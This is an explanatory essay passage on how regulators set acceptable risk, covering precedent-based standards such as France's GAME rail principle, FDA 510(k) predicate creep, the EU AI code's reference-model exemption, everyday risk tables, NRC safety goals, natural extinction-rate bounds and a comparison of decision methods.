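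Outside reviewers with no stake in the launch might catch such mistakes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

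Even a careful reviewer usually sees a safety case for only one course of action. In the launch example, a developer might prove that launching now carries a 0.5 percent risk, which meets a standard of 0.99 percent. The safety case would be sound, but waiting a year would still be the better option. To find that out, the reviewer would need a second safety case for the delayed launch and an estimate of what would be lost by waiting.

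## Using past practice as the standard

A safety code preserves what engineers have learned from collapsed bridges and burst boilers. Bootstrapping extends that idea to a whole society, using the level of risk it has reached over time as the standard for new technologies. Supporters argue that nobody can calculate the right balance between risk and benefit in advance, but that a society finds it by trial and error. Accidents lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, while excessive precautions lead to complaints about prices, and after some decades these pressures roughly cancel out. An official can then set the standard by measuring the risk that remains, without repeating the accidents and arguments. This assumes that the process has had time to work and that the people at risk could influence it.

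### Reading preferences from behaviour and from law

Revealed preferences are the trade-offs that people's behaviour seems to show. The wage studies behind the value of a statistical life rely on them. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and hunting. He proposed that the risk people accept grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, and that for the same benefit they accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and got different results, as did Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1979) with their own figures for 25 activities. Such differences matter in practice. If the benefit is ten times larger, a rule based on the cube allows 1,000 times the risk, while one based on the square allows 100 times.

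Implied preferences are the trade-offs an analyst infers from laws, court rulings and licences. In 1976 the Atomic Industrial Forum, the US nuclear industry's trade association, proposed using already licensed reactors as the benchmark for acceptable risk. The reasoning is that officials licensed those reactors under laws passed by elected representatives, and voters who found the risk too high could have pressed for stricter laws. A new reactor that is no more dangerous should therefore be acceptable too.

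However, the government licensed most of those reactors before anyone could calculate their accident risk, so the licences are weak evidence of how much risk officials meant to allow. Legislators may also have supported nuclear power for the sake of jobs or energy independence without considering the risk closely. Because the benchmark would apply to each reactor separately, it would not limit the total risk as the number of reactors grew.

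### Rules that require a product to be no worse than an earlier one

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as existing systems that do a comparable job. The official name is now GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French agency that oversees the safety of metros and trams, explains how to show that a system meets this standard. According to an earlier STRMTG guide, a 2003 decree made the principle binding on new urban systems. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies it to automated road transport.

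The word "overall" allows one danger to increase if another falls by more. Suppose an old metro line causes two expected deaths every ten years, 1.2 from falls and door accidents and 0.8 from collisions. A driverless replacement would cause 0.3 from falls and door accidents and 1.0 from collisions. Collision deaths would rise, but the total would fall to 1.3, so the new line would meet the standard. If the next line has to match this one, the standard becomes stricter with each improvement.

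Elsewhere in European rail, comparison with a similar system is one of three ways to show that a significant change is safe, according to Railway News' *The Safety Validators*. The others are following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly.

In the United States, nearly all medical devices reach the market through a comparison of this kind, known as the 510(k) pathway. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have cleared that predicate by comparing it with an older one, and some chains go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress first required this kind of review. The most dangerous devices are supposed to go through premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

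Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) point out in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* that substantial equivalence shows only that a device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is dangerous or useless, the new device may be too.

### How small differences add up

Suppose a reviewer cannot detect a 5 percent increase in risk, and each new device is 5 percent riskier than its predicate. After 15 approvals, the latest device is about twice as dangerous as the first, although each one looked as safe as its predicate. If the changes in risk were random, some devices would be safer and the changes would partly cancel out. But manufacturers usually change a device to make it cheaper or add functions, and reviewers stop only the increases in risk they notice.

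Researchers call this gradual change predicate creep. Lefkovich and Rothenberg describe the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy that combined three features. DePuy compared each feature with a different predicate. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but nobody had tested the three features together. Since all the predicates seemed safe, the implant reached the market without clinical testing. DePuy later had to recall it because it shed metal particles.

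Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. The network contains 50 devices in 15 product categories and goes back to a 1981 system for destroying tissue by freezing it. They treat a new category along the chain as a sign of predicate creep, since devices in one category should have the same use and similar technology. The network shows how far the technology moved, but not that the robot is less safe than the older instruments.

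For some products, outsiders cannot check whether the original evidence was sound. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, which examined the implants surgeons use to support weak tissue, found 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them, including Mersilene Mesh with 183 descendants, were on sale before 1976, and the FDA's website has no safety data for either. The summaries for another six were missing. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and included no clinical data. Surgeons choosing a mesh cannot see any unpublished evidence that may exist.

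*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the texts describing devices and their predicates, and found that the similarity may not have changed since 2003. This suggests that the FDA has not been accepting larger and larger differences. But differences of a constant size can still add up, as in the 5 percent example.

### What recalls show

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) provides the strongest evidence of a problem. It examined 510(k) devices recalled between 2017 and 2021 under Class I, the FDA's category for recalls of devices likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44 percent) had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices without them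 (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4), so chance is an unlikely explanation. MedTech Dive reports that a second study found a higher risk of recall among devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

A flaw could pass from a predicate to its successor, or the same careless manufacturer may have made both. Either way, a serious recall of the predicate is a useful warning about later devices. Current rules still allow manufacturers to use devices with Class I recalls as predicates.

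Other figures seem to favour the 510(k) pathway. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, estimated that 12.6 percent of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0 percent of devices with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the figures were 0.9 and 5.8 percent. But premarket approval is used for the most dangerous devices, which would probably have more recalls under any procedure. Within the 510(k) pathway, recall rates also vary by type of device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 6.2 percent for plastic surgery devices and 11.4 percent for all others.

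Critics can mislead with raw totals too. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a finding that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71 percent, involved 510(k) devices. Yet 510(k) submissions made up about 93 percent of the applications that the FDA evaluated through the two pathways from 2003 to 2007, so their share of serious recalls was smaller than their share of applications. More telling, 13 of the 80 devices belonged to the highest-risk class, which is meant to go through premarket approval.

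None of these studies compares similar devices that went through different pathways, so they cannot show how many recalls a stricter procedure would have prevented. The evidence against using devices with serious recalls as predicates is much stronger than the evidence against substantial equivalence in general.

### AI models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one

The European Union uses a similar comparison for AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers that sign up must assess any dangers they identify, as well as four specified ones: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological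 and nuclear weapons. They may release a model only if they judge these risks acceptable.

A developer can skip some of the work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each danger. To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
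- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
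- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier.

The developer has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it is not required to have independent outside evaluators test the model for that danger before release, or to give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months and might not have to publish a summary of it.

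Allowing minor increases could cause drift. Suppose a reference model scores 60 on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Its successor scores 61, and the developer disregards the increase as minor. If each new model becomes the reference for the next, ten such increases bring the score to 70. Comparing every model with the original would reveal the ten-point increase.

The code is unclear on whether a model can become a reference if its developer used the exemptions. A reference released after the code appeared must have completed the full assessment, which might exclude a model that had no outside evaluation. But the rules for the full assessment include the exemption from outside evaluation, so a developer could argue that its model had completed everything required. The AI Office could prevent most of the drift by rejecting this argument.

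Models released before the code appeared can serve as references without a full assessment, so an undetected danger in one of them could carry over to its successors. Medical devices sold before 1976 raise a similar problem. If a reference loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers such a danger, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The newer model could stay on the market during that time unless the developer has other reasons to think the model's risk is unacceptable.

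The limit on benchmark scores narrows what the provision can be used for. A company's new flagship model usually scores higher than its predecessors, so the exemption should mainly help smaller models and minor updates. The limit works less well if a test is too easy, because when the reference model already scores 98 percent, a far more capable model can gain only two points.

### When the past is a poor guide

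People may have put up with a risk because they did not know about it. From the 1920s into the 1950s, many American shoe shops used X-ray machines to check whether shoes fitted, exposing children and shop assistants to radiation. A regulator in 1940 who took past practice as the standard could have approved a new machine that gave the same dose, because the public had accepted such machines for years. But few customers understood the danger, and radiation can take decades to cause cancer.

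Using past practice as the standard can also repeat an injustice. If a city has always put its incinerators in the same poor district, the residents' long exposure could make another incinerator there look normal, even if they objected to every earlier one.

Even a fair balance goes out of date when better options appear. In the chemical plant example, new plants of design K would still meet a standard based on K after design M, which is cheaper and safer, is invented. Since M also meets the standard, the standard gives no reason to prefer it.

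A comparison with past practice can also block a good option. Suppose a city's metro causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres, cars cause 0.5, and a proposed tram would cause 0.15. A regulator who uses the metro as the standard would reject the tram. But if the tram would replace 200 million passenger-kilometres of car travel a year, it would cause 0.3 deaths a year instead of the 1.0 caused by cars. Rejecting it would therefore lead to 0.7 more deaths a year, because the tram's passengers would otherwise travel by car, not by metro.

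### Why precedent is still useful

Comparing two similar products is often easier than measuring the risk of either. Engineers may not know whether a signalling system will fail dangerously once in 10,000 years or once in 100,000, but they can be confident that a second, independent brake circuit makes it safer. Any error that affects both estimates equally cancels out. The comparison is also much cheaper than a full analysis, and manufacturers know what they have to match before they start designing.

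Old rules can contain knowledge that nobody has written down elsewhere. Lisiecki (2014), in *Preserving Railway Safety Knowledge*, describes how France's train design rules grew out of a long process of feedback and experience. An analyst who discarded such a rule because its purpose was unclear might bring back a fault that engineers had fixed decades earlier.

Precedent also makes it harder for an interested party to get the answer it wants. A company can make almost any project look good by adjusting a discount rate or an estimated probability, but it cannot change how many people died on an existing railway.

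However, it may be able to choose which railway to compare against, and the makers of hip implants and AI models have a similar choice. A regulator can limit this choice by selecting the reference itself, excluding products with serious recalls, and comparing each new product with the first in the chain as well as the most recent. None of these changes requires estimating a probability of death or putting a price on a life.

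## Comparing risks with everyday hazards and natural background levels

The French railway principle and the 510(k) pathway compare a product with an earlier one of the same kind. Other forms of bootstrapping compare a risk with less similar things. A regulator can ask whether living beside a reactor is more dangerous than riding a bicycle, or how much the reactor would add to the natural radiation from rocks and space.

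### Tables of everyday risks

In 1979 Richard Wilson, a physicist at Harvard, published a list of acts that each increase a person's chance of death by about one in a million. These are some of the entries:

| Act | Cause of death |
|---|---|
| Smoking 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer, heart disease |
| Travelling six minutes by canoe | Accident |
| Travelling 10 miles by bicycle | Accident |
| Flying 1,000 miles by jet | Accident |
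| Eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer from a mould poison |
| Living within five miles of a reactor for 50 years | Cancer after a reactor accident |

In the same year, Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee of the University of Pittsburgh ranked hazards by how many days of life expectancy the average exposed person loses. By this measure, a one in a million chance of immediate death shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to live by 21 minutes.

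| Hazard or precaution | Days of life expectancy lost |
|---|---|
| Being an unmarried man | 3,500 |
| Smoking cigarettes (men) | 2,250 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 207 |
| Fires and burns | 27 |
| Reactor accidents, estimate by critics of nuclear power | 2 |
| Reactor accidents, estimate from the Reactor Safety Study | 0.02 |
| Having a smoke alarm at home | −10 (a gain) |

Tables like these give people a sense of scale. Few people can picture a probability of 0.000001, but many have ridden a bicycle for an hour. The tables can also reveal large misjudgments, such as when a smoker worries more about a nearby reactor than about cigarettes. And they can show that a factual dispute hardly matters for some purposes. The two estimates of the loss from reactor accidents differ by a factor of 100, but even the higher one is about a hundredth of the loss from motor vehicle accidents.

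The rankings depend on the unit, however. By Wilson's figures, cycling is 100 times as dangerous as flying by jet per mile but only twice as dangerous per hour, because ten miles by bicycle takes about an hour and 1,000 miles by jet about two. Some entries also mix causes with correlations. Unmarried men die younger partly because illness and poverty make men less likely to marry, so marrying would not add 3,500 days to the average bachelor's life.

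Wilson hoped that such comparisons would help the nation decide how to improve health and reduce accidents. Cohen and Lee went further and suggested that society's priorities should roughly follow the order of their table. But priorities should depend on how much of a risk people can remove and what it costs them, and neither can be inferred from the size of the risk. Although fires rank far below being unmarried in the table, a cheap smoke alarm recovers ten of the 27 days of life expectancy lost to fires, while no agency has a cheap way to reduce the risk of being unmarried.

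The tables also omit what people get in return for each risk. Suppose a town can buy its electricity from a reactor that gives each resident a one in a million chance of death per year, or from a wind farm that costs the same and gives each resident a tenth of that risk. By Wilson's figures, both are safer than cycling 20 miles a year. But the town is choosing between the reactor and the wind farm, so the comparison with cycling is no reason to choose the reactor. People who accept one small risk have also not agreed to every other risk of the same size, and a thousand separate one-in-a-million risks add up to about one in a thousand.

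### How people respond to comparisons

Companies have often used such tables to reassure their neighbours. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, on how plant managers should explain risks. It sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable the authors expected the public to find them:

| Rank | Examples of comparisons |
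|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two different times, or a risk and an official standard |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it, or two solutions to the same problem |
| 3 | The risk from one source and the risk of the same harm from all sources |
| 4 | A risk and its costs or benefits, or a risk and other causes of the same disease |
| 5 | Unrelated risks, such as a chemical plant and smoking or driving |

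The manual advised managers to use the fifth kind only with great caution, because neighbours may feel that the company is telling them what they ought to accept. It ranked comparisons by how acceptable people would find hearing them, rather than by how well they help people decide. Comparing a risk with its benefits is essential to choosing an option but appears only in the fourth rank.

Emilie Roth and colleagues, including Fischhoff, tested the ranking in 1990. Their scenario involved a plant that used ethylene oxide, an industrial gas that can cause cancer. They asked four diverse groups of people to rate the acceptability of 14 statements that the manual gave as examples of its categories. They found no correlation between these ratings and the manual's ranking, which predicted better ratings for statements from the higher ranks.

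This is good evidence against relying on the ranking without testing it, even though experienced researchers wrote it. It is weaker evidence that comparisons with smoking or driving are harmless. The participants judged statements about a hypothetical plant, and people who live beside a real one and distrust its owner might react differently. The study also measured how acceptable the statements seemed, so it cannot show which comparisons helped people understand the risk or make a better choice.

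Even a clear comparison may miss what people are arguing about. In *Risk*, a guide to public controversies, Fischhoff argued that few controversies are only about the size of a risk. In many cases, people are really disagreeing about who gets the benefits or who has political power. If a neighbour objects that the company never asked for her consent, telling her that peanut butter is more dangerous does not address her objection.

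### Limits taken from nature

A natural standard limits an exposure by comparing it with the level that occurs without human activity. The usual argument is that humans evolved with that level and have presumably adapted to it. The standard can be set without putting a price on a life, and it can cover all sources of a pollutant together. But it gives little guidance for a new chemical, whose natural level is zero.

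Radiation is the most common example, because everyone receives some from rocks, space and their own bodies. Howard Adler of Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed that added exposure should not exceed the normal variation in this background. In 1978 Adler and Alvin Weinberg, a former director of the laboratory, put that variation at about 20 millirem a year, compared with an average background of about 100. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of radiation dose.) People move between regions whose backgrounds differ by this much without thinking about it, and researchers had not found more cancer in the regions with more radiation.

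Like other revealed preferences, this indifference may show only that people do not know about the risk. The lack of visible harm also does not show that there is none. Regulators commonly assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with about five extra cancer deaths for every 10,000 people who each receive one rem. On that assumption, 20 millirem gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer for each year of exposure. If all 230 million Americans had received that dose in 1979, it would have caused about 2,300 deaths for each year it continued. Researchers could hardly have detected these deaths among more than 400,000 cancer deaths a year.

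A small addition to a large background can therefore be well worth avoiding. Suppose a plant exposes 100,000 people to one extra millirem a year, about 1 percent of the background and far below Adler's limit. Over 40 years, the plant would be expected to cause two deaths and the background 200. A $1 million filter that stopped the plant's emissions would cost $500,000 per death avoided, which is cheap by most official standards. The 200 background deaths do not affect this calculation, because the filter cannot prevent them.

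The geochemist Clair Patterson made better use of natural levels in 1965, when he argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as people did before industry. Many experts had regarded the typical amount as natural because almost everyone they tested had it. Patterson's comparison showed that this amount included a lot of pollution. Later studies found that lead harms children's brains at levels that were once common. Average levels in American blood have fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1970s, largely because refiners took lead out of petrol.

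The pre-industrial lead level was a useful warning, but it is not enough to decide how far to reduce exposure. Removing lead from petrol was cheap compared with the harm it prevented. Replacing every old water pipe costs much more, and a city has to compare that with other ways of protecting the same children.

Natural exposures can also be dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. Humans have always lived with radon, but evolution does little to protect people from diseases that usually kill them after they have raised their children. A pipe and a fan can remove most of the gas from a house, and few homeowners with a high reading would refuse this fix just because radon is natural.

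### The US nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its own numerical goals on background risks. Its 1986 policy statement also set two qualitative goals. The first was that a nuclear plant should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

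Two numerical objectives were meant to show whether plants met these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

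Analysts usually convert these percentages into limits using an annual risk of death of about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer. The limits are 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for cancer. Together they allow 2.5 in a million per year, which equals the risk of cycling 25 miles, based on Wilson's list. A person who lived for 40 years beside a plant that reached both limits would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of it.

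The Commission thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about it, although some in the industry had argued for 1 percent. It did not claim that a higher risk would necessarily be significant. The figure is therefore based on a judgment about which added risks people would hardly notice, rather than on a comparison of the cost of safer reactors with the deaths they would prevent.

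Tying the limit to background risk can loosen it for reasons unrelated to reactors. The US death rate from accidents rose from about 34 per 100,000 people in 1992 to about 66 in 2023, largely because of drug overdoses. If regulators had recalculated the limit each year, the permitted risk of prompt death would have nearly doubled, although reactors had become no more useful and no harder to make safe.

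The numerical objectives also limit individual risk but not total harm. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people live nearby. A plant that just meets it would be expected to cause 0.01 cancer deaths a year if 5,000 people live within ten miles, and two if a million do.

Comparing a reactor with other ways of generating electricity is closer to a choice among options. The Commission believed that its 0.1 percent cancer objective also reflected this comparison, but the two can conflict. Suppose a reactor would give its neighbours a 1 in 300,000 annual risk of fatal cancer, and the coal plant that would otherwise supply the electricity would give them a 1 in 50,000 risk. The reactor fails the cancer objective, but it is much safer than the coal plant.

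The 1982 draft would also have compared the costs and benefits of improvements, even at plants that met the numerical limits, using a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. (One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten.) At five deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is $2 million per death avoided. An improvement that avoided 4,000 person-rem for $1 million would easily have met the guideline. The 1983 version ended the cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives, so nobody would have considered the same improvement at such a plant. The final policy dropped the guideline.

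### What status the goals have

In 1990 the Commission decided that its staff should use the goals to judge regulations in general rather than to license particular plants, because risk estimates were too uncertain for licensing. A sample of plants had already done better than the health objectives required. The Commission also called a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a useful benchmark for rules on preventing accidents. Core damage probability is easier to estimate than deaths among people living nearby, which also depend on the containment, the wind and how quickly people leave.

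A 2000 NRC staff paper described the policy statement as an influence on regulatory actions, not a regulation. For example, the statement influenced the guidelines that staff use to decide whether existing plants must make improvements. An undated NRC fact sheet presents the goals as the Commission's expectations for an acceptably low level of risk.

A new licensing framework for reactors, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. For events outside the standard set of design accidents, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics" acceptable to the NRC, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This wording requires applicants to calculate risk but allows measures other than the 1986 objectives. ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that a proposal on health objectives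 changed before the rule became final.

Two further proposals from 2026 would change how the agency treats risks that its limits do not address. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would keep the preference for thinly populated sites but allow reactors in more crowded areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The decision would then take into account how many people are exposed and what they gain. According to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), the other proposal would remove the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Without that duty or something like it, an operator whose emissions are below the limit has less reason to install a cheap filter.

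### The natural risk of human extinction

Some people also look to nature for a standard by which to judge technologies that could kill everyone, since asteroids and volcanoes have always threatened humanity. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high that natural risk could be. They based their calculation on how long humans have survived rather than on separate estimates for each hazard, because any list of hazards might omit one that nobody has discovered.

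Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, at a rate *μ*. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then

*P* = e^(−*μt*)

Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. Choosing a value of *P* below which the record would be too surprising, and solving for the rate, gives an upper bound:

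*μ* = −ln(*P*) / *t*

If *P* is one in ten and *t* is 200,000 years, the bound is 2.3 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. A longer record lowers the bound.

| Starting point | Years survived | Bound with *P* at 1 in 10 | Bound with *P* at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest widely accepted modern human fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
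| Origin of the genus Homo | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

*P* is the chance of surviving this long if the rate is at the bound. The chance that the true rate is above the bound differs from *P* because it also depends on how plausible high rates seemed before anyone looked at the record.

A long record of survival could also mislead, because only a species that has survived can study its own history. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world was. Scientists could not then estimate the extinction rate from that record.

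Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the time needed to develop science probably varies. In a very dangerous world, most species that developed it would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would see a short record. In the simplest model, allowing for this effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The effect becomes severe only if early science is almost impossible, which they consider implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This evidence is indirect, because making art is very different from dating fossils.

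Extinction rates in other species provide a check that depends less on human survival. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for each species. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in six million years. Both rates are well below the 200,000-year bounds.

### Whether nature can set the limit for human-made risk

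The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined during human history, which excludes nuclear weapons because they have existed only since 1945. Newer dangers can still be compared with the bound to see which are larger. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in human extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the highest bound in the table.

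Forecasts of extinction risk from AI are also higher than the natural risk. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Over the same 78 years, a natural risk of 1 in 87,000 per year adds up to about 0.09 percent. The AI estimate is only a judgment, but even if it were four times too high, the risk from AI would still be larger than the natural risk.

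A regulator who used the natural rate as the limit for tolerable risk would run into several problems. The calculation gives only a maximum for that rate, so if the true rate is 1 in 10 million per year, a technology allowed a risk of 1 in 87,000 could pose 115 times the natural risk. If ten technologies each received that allowance, together they could add a risk of more than 1 in 9,000 per year. Even the much lower bound of 1 in 870,000 means about 9,200 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion.

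Like radiation limits based on background levels, the benchmark also leaves out the alternatives. Suppose a technology adds an annual extinction risk of one in a million but removes a risk of three in a million by helping people stop pandemics. A limit of one in 10 million would forbid the technology, although humanity would be safer with it.

People need not accept a natural risk just because it is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that limited money may do more good if spent on the larger dangers that humans create, but that reducing natural risks may still be worth the cost. For example, telescopes have found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a small cost compared with the harm an impact could do.

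## How the three methods score against each other

Fischhoff and colleagues compared professional judgment, bootstrapping and formal analysis on seven criteria, scoring each method from 0 to 10. The scores were the five authors' own judgments, not measurements of how the methods had performed.

### The seven criteria

- *Comprehensive.* The method deals with everything that makes the decision hard, including disputed values, uncertain facts and the definition of the problem.
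- *Logically sound.* The conclusion follows from the evidence and values that went in, and does not change when someone merely rewords a question.
- *Practical.* Real people can apply the method to a real problem with the time, money and data they have.
- *Open to evaluation.* Outsiders can see the assumptions and look for mistakes.
- *Politically acceptable.* The people with the power to block a decision will tolerate the way it was reached.
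- *Compatible with institutions.* Agencies and courts can use the method under their existing laws and procedures.
- *Conducive to learning.* Each decision leaves a record that helps people make the next one better.

These criteria can conflict. An analysis that covers every option and consequence may be finished years after the regulator needed it. A high score can also reflect a flaw, since a method may suit an agency because it spares officials from explaining their decisions.

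### Scores for hazards in general

One set of scores rated each method's potential across all hazards. Formal analysis scored higher than bootstrapping on every criterion, so anyone who accepts the scores should prefer it, whatever weight each criterion gets. Professional judgment scored higher than formal analysis on some criteria and lower on others, so the choice between those two depends on the weights.

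The scores in this table are invented to show how the weights work, but they follow the same overall pattern as the authors' scores.

| Criterion | Professional judgment | Bootstrapping | Formal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Logically sound | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Practical | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Open to evaluation | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Politically acceptable | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Compatible with institutions | 9 | 3 | 5 |
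| Conducive to learning | 4 | 2 | 7 |

A building inspector who makes 500 decisions a year might care most about practicality and fit with existing procedures. Suppose those two criteria each get 30 percent of the weight and the other five get 8 percent each. Professional judgment then scores 0.3 × (8 + 9) + 0.08 × (4 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 4), or about 6.8, and formal analysis scores 5.8.

A national commission that will decide once whether to allow a new kind of reactor might instead give comprehensiveness and logical soundness 30 percent of the weight each. With those weights, formal analysis scores higher, 7.1 to 4.8.

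| Weights | Professional judgment | Bootstrapping | Formal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Inspector's | 6.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Commission's | 4.8 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Professional judgment scores highest when practicality and institutional fit, weighted equally, together carry more than 44 percent of the total weight and the other five criteria share the rest. The inspector and the commission can therefore agree on every score and still choose different methods if they weight the criteria differently.

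### Scores for a new technology

Fischhoff and colleagues also rated how well each method was likely to perform when a society decides the fate of a new technology. Professional judgment scored lower than in the general ratings, and formal analysis at least matched it on every criterion. The drop is plausible because nobody has yet had the chance to learn from a new technology's failures.

In the invented example, suppose professional judgment falls to 5 on the three criteria where it was ahead and nothing else changes. With the inspector's weights, it now scores 4.6 and formal analysis still scores 5.8. No set of weights can make professional judgment score higher than formal analysis, and it ties only if all the weight goes to the three criteria on which the methods are equal.

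A small change in the scores can overturn a result like this. If someone raises professional judgment's score for practicality from 5 to 6, professional judgment can win again, although with the other six criteria weighted equally, practicality would need more than 71 percent of the total weight.

The first set of ratings covers each method's potential across all hazards, while the second covers its likely performance on new technologies. Because both the question and the hazards changed, a reader cannot tell how much of the fall in professional judgment's ratings comes from the technology being new and how much from rating likely performance instead of potential.

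### Why the choice of method is political

Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that choosing a method is a political act, since the weights reflect what people care about. The choice also affects who has power. Professional judgment favours engineers and the companies that employ them, bootstrapping favours whoever benefited from past decisions, and formal analysis favours people who can afford analysts.

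A current American example is the choice between counting costs alone and weighing them against benefits. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, describe an executive order under which savings from repeals must significantly exceed the total added cost of a year's new regulations. White House guidance on the order effectively gives each agency a budget for regulatory costs. Agencies must still prepare cost-benefit analyses of major rules, but the government has withdrawn the 2023 instructions for these analyses and gone back to the 2003 version.

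Suppose one rule costs companies $10 million a year and prevents 20 deaths, while another costs the same and prevents none. Repealing either one frees the same $10 million in the agency's cost budget. A cost-benefit analysis would favor keeping the first rule and repealing the second. Officials who adopt a cost budget have decided that total cost to business deserves its own limit, a judgment they can't verify by calculation.

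### Several methods, in several rounds

Fischhoff and colleagues advised decision makers to use more than one method and to repeat the analysis in rounds, with time for criticism in between. For the reactor with weak backup cooling, a regulator could ask engineers for their judgment, compare the reactor with others already running, and do a rough cost-benefit calculation. If the engineers call the reactor safe but the calculation favours a $60 million repair, the regulator can investigate why the results differ. The engineers may have noticed that operators could cool the core by hand, or they may never have considered the cost of an evacuation.

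Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they rely on different information. When the same engineers judge whether the risk is acceptable and supply the accident probability for the calculation, one mistake can lead both methods to the same wrong answer.

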